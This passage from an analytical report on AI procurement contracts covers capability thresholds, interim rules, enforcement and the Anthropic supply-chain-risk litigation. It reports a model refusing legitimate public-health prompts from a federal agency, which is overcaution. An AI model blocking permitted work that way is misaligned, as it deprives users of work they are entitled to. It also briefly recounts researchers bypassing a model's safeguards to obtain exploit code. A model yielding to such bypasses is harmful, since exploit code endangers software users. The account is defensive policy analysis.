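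Under the published terms, the panel had a role only after OpenAI declared AGI. This addressed Microsoft's concern about a premature declaration but offered no way to challenge OpenAI for not declaring it. That probably seemed reasonable because OpenAI had more to gain from declaring AGI, which would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's revenue-share payments.

The same design would fail in the document-reading contract because the developer would lose something by reporting that its model could operate a computer, and it could avoid the panel by making no declaration. The agency would need its own right to start a review, and the panel would need access to the model even if the developer thought the review unnecessary.

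#### How the clause ended

On February 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for establishing it were unchanged. On April 27, they announced another amendment without mentioning AGI. Under this amendment, the revenue-share payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026).

Willison concluded from that wording that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. The published terms are good evidence for this because they no longer make payments or model rights depend on AGI, but the companies haven't released the contract itself. OpenAI does not appear to have declared AGI before the change, so the panel probably never had a declaration to verify.

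OpenAI said the new agreement offered greater predictability. Dates and a payment cap are much easier to apply than a definition of AGI, and they could replace it because the clause mainly divided money and commercial rights. An agency that wants to control what a document-reading model does can't make the same substitution, because the model may learn to close complaints long before the date the parties choose.

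## What should happen when a threshold is crossed?

In most cases, the new ability should stay switched off, the rest of the service should continue at the old price, and the two sides should have a fixed time to agree on new rules. These interim terms matter more than the duty to negotiate, because they determine which side is under more pressure to settle. An agency can start with milder consequences than those in the OpenAI–Microsoft clause, which gave the companies a lot to fight over by making exclusive rights and revenue payments depend on one finding.

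### From notice to exit

The table lists seven possible consequences, from the mildest to the strongest.

| Consequence | In the document-reading contract | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The integrator tells the contracting officer that the successor can operate a computer | Nothing changes unless somebody acts on it |
| Retesting | An evaluator tries the successor on a copy of the case system | Costs money and takes weeks |
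| Added logging or human approval | An official approves each change to a record | Takes staff time, and people may approve without looking |
| Narrower or wider uses | Computer control stays off, or analysts check fewer summaries | Gives up a useful function, or lets more mistakes through |
| Duty to renegotiate | The two sides have 60 days to agree on new rules | They may not agree |
| Suspension | The agency stops using the model | Analysts lose the reading service too |
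| Exit with continuity | The agency changes suppliers while the integrator keeps the reader running | The agency pays for two systems for a while |

Weak evidence is enough for a consequence that causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. One odd entry in the logs could justify a retest, but ending the contract would require much stronger evidence. If the possible harm is severe, though, the agency should suspend the model first and test it afterward.

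GSA's clause gives an agency notice, a test period and the right to suspend the model, but it lacks the two things the document-reading agency would want most, an approval step and a partial restriction. The clause does require contractors to supply guidance, documentation and "technical capability" when compliance depends on how they configure the model, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. An agency could write a similar duty for an approval step, requiring the integrator to build the screen on which officials approve the model's actions.

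Human approval quickly takes up a lot of staff time. Suppose the office handles 50,000 complaints a year and the model proposes three changes to each record. At one minute per approval, officials would spend 2,500 hours a year approving changes, which is more than one full-time job. Many would soon approve them without thinking. If officials approved only the decision to close a complaint and the system logged all other changes, approvals would take about 830 hours, and each one would matter to someone outside the agency.

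A duty to renegotiate is unusual because it requires the parties to negotiate but not to agree. Drafters of large construction contracts face a similar choice. Some list particular risks, such as unexpected ground conditions, and specify who pays, while others leave the parties to negotiate an adjustment once a problem has appeared. Leaving the adjustment open makes the contract easier to sign, but one side may depend heavily on the other by the time they negotiate.

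### Who controls what the contract leaves out?

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties must do in every situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and writing it all down would cost too much. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) asked who decides what happens in situations the contract doesn't cover. They distinguish specific rights, which the contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. Residual rights over an asset belong to its owner.

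Their example is a publisher that hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book. The publisher then learns that a second print run would be profitable, but the contract doesn't mention one, so whoever owns the press can decide whether it happens. The two sides will probably agree on a second run, since both can gain, but a printer that owns the press can charge more because it can refuse.

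The document-reading contract doesn't mention computer control. The developer runs the model in its own cloud, so it can decide whether to offer the function. If the agency ran a copy of the model on its own servers, it would have more say in that decision.

The agency should not necessarily take control every time a threshold is crossed. Grossman and Hart argue that when one side gains the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, the other side loses that right and has less reason to invest. A developer that had to hand over a copy of its model and let the agency make every later decision might put less effort into improving that copy. Memorandum 11, which requires national security agencies to keep vendors from controlling their AI systems, could have this effect.

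### The hold-up problem

Suppose the agency is considering a $4 million project to connect the document reader to its case system. It would have to convert old files, rewrite its procedures and train its staff. The finished system would be worth $7 million over the life of the contract, for a net value of $3 million. Of that $7 million, about $3 million would come from faster reading and the rest from letting the model update cases. For simplicity, these benefits are calculated after subtracting the ordinary price of the service.

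The contract requires the two sides to renegotiate if a successor model crosses a threshold, but it doesn't say what happens in the meantime. The agency spends its $4 million, the successor crosses the threshold, and the integrator keeps the whole system off until they reach a deal. The agency can't recover its $4 million, so they bargain over the full $7 million. If they split it equally, the agency receives $3.5 million and loses $500,000 overall. An agency that foresees this won't start the project, even though the project is worth $3 million net of its cost. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

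An interim rule changes the result even if the parties never have to live under it for long. Let *d* be the value, in millions of dollars, that the agency would still get from the system if the talks failed. The agency can count on *d*, so the two sides split only the remaining 7 − *d*. The agency's share is:

*d* + (7 − *d*)/2 = (7 + *d*)/2

The agency recovers its $4 million if *d* is at least 1. If the reading service keeps running during a dispute, *d* is 3 and the agency receives $5 million, for a gain of $1 million.

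The integrator may have to invest too. Suppose it must spend $1.5 million on an approval screen and an audit log that no other customer will use. The project still has a net value of $1.5 million, but the interim rule can now also be too generous to the agency.

| Agency's value if talks fail (*d*) | Agency's share | Agency's gain after spending $4 million | Integrator's share | Integrator's gain after spending $1.5 million |
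|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $3.5 million | −$0.5 million | $3.5 million | $2 million |
| $1 million | $4 million | $0 | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| $3 million | $5 million | $1 million | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| $5 million | $6 million | $2 million | $1 million | −$0.5 million |

Both sides gain only if *d* is between $1 million and $4 million. If the contract gave the agency every function during a dispute, it would protect the agency's $4 million, but the integrator would have no reason to build the controls.

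The equal split is an assumption. An integrator that hopes to sell to other agencies may not use its full bargaining power against this one, and Grossman and Hart leave such repeated dealings out of their model. They also assume that both sides know the same facts and can renegotiate at no cost, so the two sides always reach an efficient deal. That is optimistic for AI, because the developer usually knows more about the AI model than the agency. If the agency suspects that the developer is hiding a problem, it may turn down a deal that would benefit both.

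The parties could avoid some of the bargaining by including computer control in the original contract as an option with a set price. They could also share the $4 million cost. Sharing works for equipment and outside consultants, because the integrator can inspect the invoices, but it is much harder for the effort managers put into getting a reluctant office to change how it works.

### What both sides know and what a court can establish

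Information is observable if both parties have it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a court. Rubinstein and Wolinsky credit Grossman and Hart with first making this distinction. After a month with the successor model, the agency and the integrator may both know that it takes actions nobody asked for. In court, however, one side would call this a dangerous new ability and the other would blame a few badly worded prompts.

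*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) models a buyer and a seller who can renegotiate their contract at any time. A court can see whether the sale took place and how much the buyer paid, but not what the goods were worth or what they cost to make. If the sale fails, the court can't tell which side blocked it. Hart and Moore found that the parties generally invest too little under these conditions.

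Their result is a reason to avoid a clause that only requires the parties to "negotiate in good faith". If the talks about computer control fail, each side will blame the other, and each may have emails that plausibly support its account. An interim rule should therefore apply regardless of who is at fault.

An agreed test lets the parties prove in court some of what they could otherwise only observe. It is hard to prove that a model "has become too independent", but easy to prove that the named evaluator reported that it completed 142 of 200 tasks. A court still couldn't verify how much the new function is worth to the agency, so the parties would have to bargain over the price.

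Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994) were more optimistic than Hart and Moore. In *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, they showed that the parties can typically invest efficiently if the original contract controls how they renegotiate. The contract has to give one side all the bargaining power and set default terms that apply if the talks fail. The side with the bargaining power keeps every extra dollar its own investment creates, so it invests the right amount. The other side can expect only what the default terms give it, so those terms have to reward its investment properly.

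A contract can shift bargaining power by making delay expensive for one side. Aghion and colleagues suggest a penalty, or a deposit that a party gets back without interest once both sides agree. At an interest rate of 5%, a $500,000 deposit would cost the integrator only about $2,000 a month, which is too little to matter when millions are at stake. A large penalty would have more effect, but bidders would charge more to cover the risk.

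The proposal also uses specific performance, in which a court makes a party do what it promised. Chakravarty and MacLeod (2008), in *Contracting in the Shadow of the Law*, object that economic models typically assume courts enforce contracts this way, when legally they don't. They argue that standard American construction contracts are an efficient response. These contracts set out who has authority over the project and regulate the parties' bargaining power after signing. Under a common form, the builder has to make even major changes the client orders, and the client pays the cost plus a fee. The builder therefore can't stop partway through and demand a new price.

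The same reasoning favors an interim rule that the agency can apply without going to court. The agency runs the case system, so its administrators can withhold the permission the model needs to close a complaint. The integrator's promise to leave a feature off in the developer's cloud is weaker, because the agency may have to go to court to enforce it.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration for the document-reading contract. No agency has adopted it, and lawyers would need to fit it to the rest of the contract. The Open Contracting Partnership lists several sets of model AI clauses that could supply the ordinary terms around it, including ones for the European Union and the Australian government.

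> **Changes in what the model can do**
>
> 1. *Test.* Before a successor model enters service, the Evaluator tests it on a copy of the case system. The Contractor provides access within 10 days of the Agency's request. The Evaluator reports to both parties within 20 days of receiving access.
> 2. *Action threshold.* If the model completes at least 87 of 200 office tasks without human help, it may not operate other systems until the Contracting Officer approves this in writing.
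> 3. *Reading threshold.* If the model makes a material error in no more than 40 of 2,000 test files, analysts may check one in twenty of its summaries instead of all of them.
> 4. *Judge.* The Evaluator is the laboratory named in the schedule. Either party may object to the scoring of particular tasks within 5 days of a report. The Evaluator rules on the objection within 10 days, and its ruling binds both parties under this clause.
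> 5. *Deadline.* If the model crosses the action threshold, the parties have 60 days to agree on supervision rules and a price for the new function.
> 6. *Interim rule.* Until the Evaluator reports, the old model stays in service. If the old model is unavailable, or the successor has crossed the action threshold, the successor may only read documents, and the Agency withholds the successor's permission to change case records. The price of reading stays the same. If the 60 days end without agreement, this rule continues until the contract ends.
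> 7. *Missing test.* If the Contractor does not provide access on time, the parties treat the successor as having crossed the action threshold but not the reading threshold.

Both thresholds allow for measurement error, in opposite directions. The action threshold is 6.5 percentage points below half, which gives the agency the benefit of the doubt. For the reading threshold, if the agency's own staff made material errors in 60 of the same 2,000 files and a model made them in 40, chance would be unlikely to explain the model's lead.

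The interim rule keeps the reading service going, which in the hold-up example is worth $3 million to the agency. The integrator can't threaten to turn off the whole system, but it still has something valuable to sell.

### The clause in three cases

#### A clear crossing

The integrator provides access on day 10, and the evaluator reports on day 30. The successor completed 142 of the 200 tasks and made material errors in 31 of the 2,000 files, so it has crossed both thresholds.

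The agency starts using the successor for reading, and analysts check one summary in twenty. If the office produces 50,000 summaries a year and each check takes six minutes, this cuts checking time from 5,000 hours a year to 250. But at the error rate in the test, about 740 faulty summaries a year would go unchecked. The agency has to decide before signing whether it can accept that many, because the contractor will price its bid on the rules in the clause.

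Computer control stays off while the two sides talk. On day 75, they agree that the model may fill in case records and that an official will approve each closure. If they had still disagreed on day 90, the agency would have gone without computer control, which it had never had, and the integrator would still have been paid for reading.

#### A disputed score

Suppose the successor completes 91 tasks. The parties agreed on a threshold of 87, so under the clause the integrator can't object that the model completed fewer than half of the 200 tasks.

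The integrator can still object to particular results. It says that in six of the successful tasks, a member of the evaluator's staff closed a pop-up window that had confused the model, which counts as human help. The evaluator watches the recordings and agrees about three of the tasks. The score falls to 88, but the model has still crossed the threshold. If the evaluator had agreed about five, the score would have been 86 and the restriction wouldn't have applied.

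The objection takes at most 15 days, and the agency is protected throughout because the successor has read-only access. Because the integrator had to see the recordings, the evaluator should replace those tasks before the next test, and someone must pay for that. GSA's March draft avoided that expense by letting the government keep its methods secret. According to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), the government could then have terminated the contract for cause. The contractor could not have cited the pop-up windows in its defense.

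#### A vendor that declines to test

In the last case, the integrator is willing to allow the test, but the developer refuses because it thinks the test would reveal trade secrets. After ten days without access, the parties treat the successor as able to operate a computer but not as reliable enough for lighter checks. Nobody has to establish whether the developer's reason was genuine.

The agency keeps the old model until the developer stops running it. Analysts can then use the successor to read and summarize records, but every summary is checked and the model can't change the records. The developer loses the chance to sell the new function, which may change its mind.

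This outcome isn't entirely safe, because the agency is using a model that nobody outside the developer has tested, and blocking access to case records won't stop the model from misusing something else on the network. The developer could sign a statement about what the model can do, much as contractors already use attestations from subcontractors to show that they comply with GSA's clause. The statement would give the agency recourse if it proved false, but it couldn't show how the model behaves with the agency's own files and settings. For a dangerous ability such as hacking, the clause should keep an untested model off the network, even if analysts have to read the files themselves.

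### Side effects

People who could be hurt by a test result have a reason to avoid testing. A developer may skip tests of office work before release, and an agency manager may put off a test that could lead to thousands of approvals. GSA's notice duty has this weakness because its seven days start only when the contractor identifies a change. The illustrative clause requires a test for every successor and penalizes a missing one. At $50,000 each, four tests would cost $200,000, nearly 7% of the $3 million contract. The clause could also promise that a contractor won't face termination for cause merely because it reported a new ability early, but the agency would then give up a possible claim against a contractor that let the problem develop.

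The action threshold would also give developers a reason to aim for 86 completed tasks, because a model that completes 86 may operate the case system freely, while one that completes 87 may not operate it at all. Part of the risk is higher for the less capable models that the threshold leaves unrestricted. A model that completes 80 tasks fails at 120, and some of those failures could involve closing the wrong complaint.

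A better draft would initially let every model, whatever its score, propose changes to case records, but require an official to approve each closure. A score of 87 would then start the talks about unsupervised work instead of turning a function off overnight. Officials would spend about 830 hours a year on approvals, even if the model would never have made a mistake. A more capable model would also stay connected to the case system during the talks, so this is the wrong choice if the ability is dangerous. Adding intermediate levels of approval would make each change smaller, but on a 200-task test, if the score bands were narrower than about 14 percentage points, chance would mostly determine which band a model fell into.

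If a new model would lead to tests, negotiations and restrictions, the integrator may keep supplying the old one as long as possible, or ask the developer for a version that reads well and does little else. The agency may be happy with a reading-only model, which is close to what it ordered. If it wants the latest version, the contract can require the integrator to offer each new commercial release within, say, 45 days. The integrator should also be able to charge for improved reading while the parties discuss the model's other capabilities. With more frequent upgrades, the agency pays for more testing, and its analysts may have to learn a new model several times a year.

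The last danger is that the agency loses a tool in the middle of its work. In February 2026, federal agencies had to stop using Anthropic's technology after what Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the government's "very public breakup" with the company. That order was political, but a suspension triggered by a test result would leave an analyst with 300 unread files facing the same problem. An agency without a fallback may also hesitate to suspend a model that it has good reason to distrust.

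The contract could let the agency finish cases it has already started, require the integrator to keep the reading service running for 90 days after notice of an exit, and provide for a second company's model on standby. If the standby model cost 10% of the contract price, the agency would pay $100,000 a year for something it might never use. During a long exit period, analysts would also keep using a model the agency has decided to drop, so the contract needs an exception for immediate danger.

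The agency also needs to own the prompts, test files and logs it would take to a new supplier. In their study of insurance sales, Grossman and Hart put more weight on who owns the client list than on how the insurer pays the agent. An independent agent owns the list, while an agent employed by the insurer doesn't. For the document reader, the prompts, test files and logs are the equivalent of that list. If the integrator owns them, the agency has to rebuild them before it can leave. Owning them lets the agency try another model on the same 2,000 files within days, and the integrator will know that when the two negotiate.

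## Can either side enforce such a clause?

An agency can usually enforce a capability-contingent clause immediately, by withholding the model's permissions or stopping its use, while a vendor usually has to keep working and claim money later. Either side first has to notice the breach, and whoever runs the model holds most of the evidence. The government also has powers outside the contract, and in 2026 it used two of them against Anthropic.

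### When the agency breaks the clause

Suppose the document reader's successor has crossed the action threshold in the illustrative clause, so it may not operate other systems until the contracting officer approves. To clear a backlog, an office manager has an administrator let it change case records anyway. The integrator would have charged $400,000 a year for this function, which the agency now gets free.

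Because this is a FAR contract, the integrator uses the Contract Disputes Act. It sends the contracting officer a written claim for a specific sum. Because the sum is over $100,000, it must also certify that the claim is accurate and made in good faith. The officer has 60 days to decide or to say when a decision will come. If the officer refuses to pay, the integrator has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals, or a year to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Missing the deadline for a decision counts as a refusal. The process can take years, though the government owes interest if it loses.

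The integrator should write to the contracting officer as soon as it notices the problem. The manager had no authority to buy anything, so the agency could argue that it never ordered the extra function.

In the meantime, the standard commercial clause requires the integrator to "proceed diligently" with the work. A serious enough breach by the government can excuse a contractor from continuing. But if the integrator stops and a judge later finds the breach too minor, the integrator is in default.

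Money is a reasonable remedy here because computer control has a price, but it is a poor remedy when the clause forbids a use. Suppose a contract bars the military from using a model in weapons until it passes a test, and the military does so before then. The developer has received its full fee, so it would struggle to prove a loss, and a vendor generally can't get a court order making an agency honor a contract. The developer could try to end the agreement, but as Tillipman points out, that means withdrawing the technology entirely, and only after the forbidden use has happened.

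A dispute between the Navy and the German software company Bitmanagement shows how little the government can end up paying when it breaks a usage limit. The company let the Navy install its 3D software widely if the Navy used a tracking program to limit how many people ran it at once. The Navy copied the software onto hundreds of thousands of computers without effective tracking. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that this infringed the company's copyright. The company had asked for many millions of dollars, but the trial court awarded it $154,400.

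A vendor with an other transaction agreement may find the clause even harder to enforce. If the parties wrote no dispute terms, the vendor may be able to sue for breach in the Court of Federal Claims, but no official has to answer its complaint by a set date. The agreement should therefore name an official outside the program office to hear disputes, set a deadline for the decision, and state what the model may do until then.

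### When the vendor breaks it

Suppose the integrator turns on computer control in a software update without waiting for the test, and the model closes 300 complaints before a clerk notices.

The agency's administrators can protect it the same day by withdrawing the model's permission, without asking a court or the integrator. The contracting officer can then require the integrator to redo the faulty work at no charge, reduce the price, or give notice that the agency will terminate for cause if the problem continues. To recover money, the officer issues a decision demanding it, which the integrator must appeal if it disagrees. A board or court then considers the dispute afresh and isn't bound by the officer's opinion.

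Getting compensation is harder because, under the standard commercial clause, a contractor generally isn't liable for the knock-on costs of defects in work the agency has accepted. If reopening each of 300 complaints takes $80 of staff time, the agency could have to pay the $24,000 itself. The parties can avoid a dispute over these costs by agreeing at signing on a fixed sum for each unauthorized change, as long as the sum is a reasonable forecast of the cost.

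An agency that buys a developer's system only through an integrator has no contract claim against the developer. If the developer switched on the function, the agency has to claim against the integrator, which then recovers what it can under the developer's own terms. A developer with a complaint about the agency normally has to persuade the integrator to bring the claim on its behalf, and the integrator may not want to sue its own customer. In 2024 a federal appeals court let the software company Avue pursue a claim over a license that a reseller had included in its government contract. The court decided that a board could hear the case, but did not decide whether the license gave Avue enforceable rights.

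#### False test reports

The False Claims Act can apply to a developer that has no contract with the government, because it covers anyone who knowingly causes another company to submit a false claim. It also applies to other transaction agreements, since it covers every kind of request for federal money.

Suppose a contract pays an extra $20,000 a month once the model passes a reading test that the vendor runs. The vendor runs the test five times, reports the best result as if it were the only one, and sends 12 monthly invoices. The government has paid $240,000 that it didn't owe. Triple damages would be $720,000, and penalties at the 2025 rates would add between about $172,000 and $343,000. An engineer who saw the other four results could bring the case and keep 15% to 30% of the recovery.

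The government or the whistleblower has to show that the vendor knew the report was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or was reckless, so an honest error isn't enough. A report that a model completed 86 of 200 tasks isn't false merely because a second test gives 92. The falsehood also has to matter to the decision to pay. The Supreme Court has said that if an agency keeps paying after learning the truth, that is strong evidence that the falsehood didn't matter. A contract can help by stating which results change the price or the permitted uses, and by requiring the vendor to report every attempt.

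The vendor has no equivalent remedy. If the agency misreports its own test to get a price cut, the vendor can bring only an ordinary contract claim.

### Breaches that nobody notices

What each side can detect depends mainly on where the model runs.

| | Vendor's own cloud | Government's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the prompts | Vendor, unless the contract prevents it | Government |
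| Who can replace the model unnoticed | Vendor | Government |
| Who can cut off a forbidden use | Either side | Government |
| Breach most likely to go unseen | A decline in the model | A forbidden use |

The best evidence of what a vendor can see after deployment comes from Anthropic's lawsuit in California. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what the company can see once the Pentagon deploys Claude Gov, and the government didn't dispute the account. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot stop anything. The judge called the company's usage limits "purely contractual". If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned about it only through press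 reports, if at all.

A vendor can also ask questions, but Anthropic's experience suggests this is risky. One of its executives made a comment to a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, then listed the company's questioning among his reasons for calling it a security threat. Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to the use, and the record shows no attempt to stop it. A clause would work better if it gave the vendor an explicit right to ask whether a use had breached the contract, and named an official with the right clearance who had to answer yes or no within, say, ten days, so that the vendor wouldn't need to learn anything about the operation.

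When the vendor runs the model, the agency's analysts may not notice that a cheaper or altered version has replaced the one they tested, especially if its summaries still read well. If the share of summaries with material errors doubled from 2% to 4%, the agency would expect a check of 200 files to find four such summaries from the old model and eight from the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce. It would need about 1,100 files from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The 2,000-file set in the illustrative clause is large enough, but only if the agency runs it again after the model enters service. The vendor will have seen those files by then, so the agency should replace some of them each time.

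GSA's seven-day notice duty doesn't solve this, because a contractor that never identifies a change never has to report it. The contract could instead require a named test every month and start the seven days when the results come in, or when the changed model enters service. Either date appears in a log, whereas proving when a company "identified" a change means going through its employees' messages.

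### Can the vendor's safeguards do the job?

Tillipman argues that technical controls, unlike a contract, may be able to stop a forbidden use as it happens. There is some evidence for this. In 2025 Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The safeguards did control a government user, but they blocked legitimate public health work. Anthropic, its partners and the government then had to work together to make the model suitable for the agency, according to the California court.

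But vendor-run safeguards protect only the systems the vendor runs, so Claude Gov lost most of that protection when it moved onto military networks.

Refusals that the developer trains into a model do stay in it after delivery. The Pentagon can't easily remove them from a model it receives as a finished product, and the developer can't change them remotely. They therefore suit a fixed ban better than a capability-contingent clause. Even after an evaluator reports that a model has passed its weapons test, the model will keep refusing until the developer trains a new one and the Pentagon tests and approves it. In the document-reading contract, by contrast, an administrator can change the model's access to the case system in minutes.

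Users can also get around safeguards. In June 2026, Amazon researchers bypassed those on Claude Fable 5 and got it to write code that exploited software flaws. Anthropic's new classifier blocked their technique in over 99% of cases, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an account of that summer by the law firm Spencer Fane. If the rate were exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

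A classifier also can't detect a purpose that isn't evident from its input. It can detect an instruction to close a complaint or attack a browser, but a request to summarize 400 messages looks the same whether the user is investigating a foreign spy or building a file on an American journalist. Technical controls are therefore much more useful for enforcing clauses about what the model does than clauses about why someone is using it.

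#### If the safeguards block a lawful order

OpenAI's agreement lets the company control its safety stack, while Memorandum 11 requires national security agencies to make sure that no vendor can disable a system on its own. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, so it doesn't change an agreement that the Pentagon has already signed. Legally, OpenAI keeps its discretion until the two sides amend the agreement or the Pentagon ends it. During an operation, the company would also prevail in practice, because a request it blocked would stay blocked during any legal dispute.

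In the longer term, the Pentagon has the stronger position. It can insist on different terms in the next agreement or buy from another company, so a safeguard that blocks something it badly needs may work only once. Tillipman quotes Sam Altman's prediction that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would in effect offer to "do whatever you want".

The America First Policy Institute told the court in Anthropic's case that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can be an operational risk even if the vendor means no harm. On that view, the government has more reason to exclude a vendor that is better able to enforce its limits.

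### The Anthropic designation in court

On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" of its models, according to the California court. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the models without restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26.

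The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense, and that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day, Michael e-mailed Anthropic about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

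Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The 2018 law requires a company to file its challenge within 60 days in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

| | 2011 law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 2018 law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
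| Court | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Designation blocked, March 26 | Designation left in force, April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2-1, September 25 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

#### The California rulings

The March order restored the situation that existed before the dispute but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully. In August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The judge found that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond before blacklisting it.

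The judge's reading of "supply-chain risk" matters most for contract drafting. Michael had argued that Anthropic's restrictions gave it an "operational veto", and that this met the definition. The judge disagreed because the 2011 law is about "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms", so stubbornly insisting on a term doesn't make a vendor an adversary.

The government's technical case also changed during the lawsuit. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic explained that it couldn't reach a deployed model, the government argued instead that the company might hide something harmful in a future version. The judge noted that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it and decides when to install it, and that the government had no evidence that these tests were inadequate.

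Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The law allows a designation only if less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and the record contained no discussion of any. The Pentagon could have ended its contracts in the ordinary way, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

#### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The appeals court was more deferential from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the designation, describing Anthropic's possible losses as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". It gave more weight to the military's control over its AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

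Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that a model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Their concern would apply to any developer's model. The government had conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other black-box models.

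Those two judges formed the majority on September 25. Katsas's opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) attributes the exclusion to the company's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use posed a risk covered by the 2018 law (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It also rejected the constitutional claims. The headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) summarizes the free speech ruling, which was that the designation resulted from the company's refusal to agree to contract terms, not from its speech.

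Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government".

The two rulings are formally consistent because the courts applied different laws. The government had made this argument after losing in California, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The wording of the 2018 law probably helped the government, since "any person" plainly includes an American company with no hostile intent. But the difference in wording doesn't explain why the courts reached opposite conclusions about free speech after looking at much the same conduct.

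Anthropic has asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that "no other court can revisit" the decision because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*), although the Supreme Court still could. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request appeared to be still pending in late November, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 law stands for now, despite the company's win in California.

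#### Asking for a limit after the ruling

Neither court required the Pentagon to buy Claude. A vendor that insists on a limit has always risked losing the sale. Under the D.C. Circuit's decision, it may also lose subcontracting work on other companies' military projects, which can be worth much more. Anthropic estimated that the original measures, including Hegseth's wider ban on business with contractors, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the $200 million ceiling on its Pentagon agreement.

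Integrators have a reason to be cautious too. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping entirely may be more than the law requires. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that, during the California case, the Justice Department said the designation under the 2011 law didn't stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. But an integrator choosing between two similar models may still prefer the one it can use without legal advice.

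The decision doesn't make contract limits unlawful, and OpenAI's agreement contains several. A vendor would probably be safer proposing a capability-contingent clause before signing, with a government official as the judge, a test the Pentagon can repeat, and no need for officials to get the company's permission during operations. Michael said Anthropic had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits, and he treated this as a demand for a role in operational decisions. A vendor may also want to keep any disagreement private, since Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that the ruling will make contractors more careful about publicity. The public would then know even less about the limits on military AI.

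### Powers from outside the contract

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize orders needed for national defense. It is unclear whether the act could have removed Anthropic's restrictions. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject such an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or if the supplier doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were regular terms, and that a model retrained without its refusals was a new product that it didn't supply. The government could have answered that an emergency power would be of little use if a seller's terms could defeat it. Nobody tested either argument, because Hegseth chose the designation instead.

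The act could still affect the document-reading agency. A developer that diverts computing power to a priority military order generally isn't liable for damages to customers whose contracts it can't fulfill as a result. The threat also makes a vendor's right to leave less certain. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude until a replacement was ready.

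#### The June export-control order

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check every user's nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone. They stayed offline until July 1.

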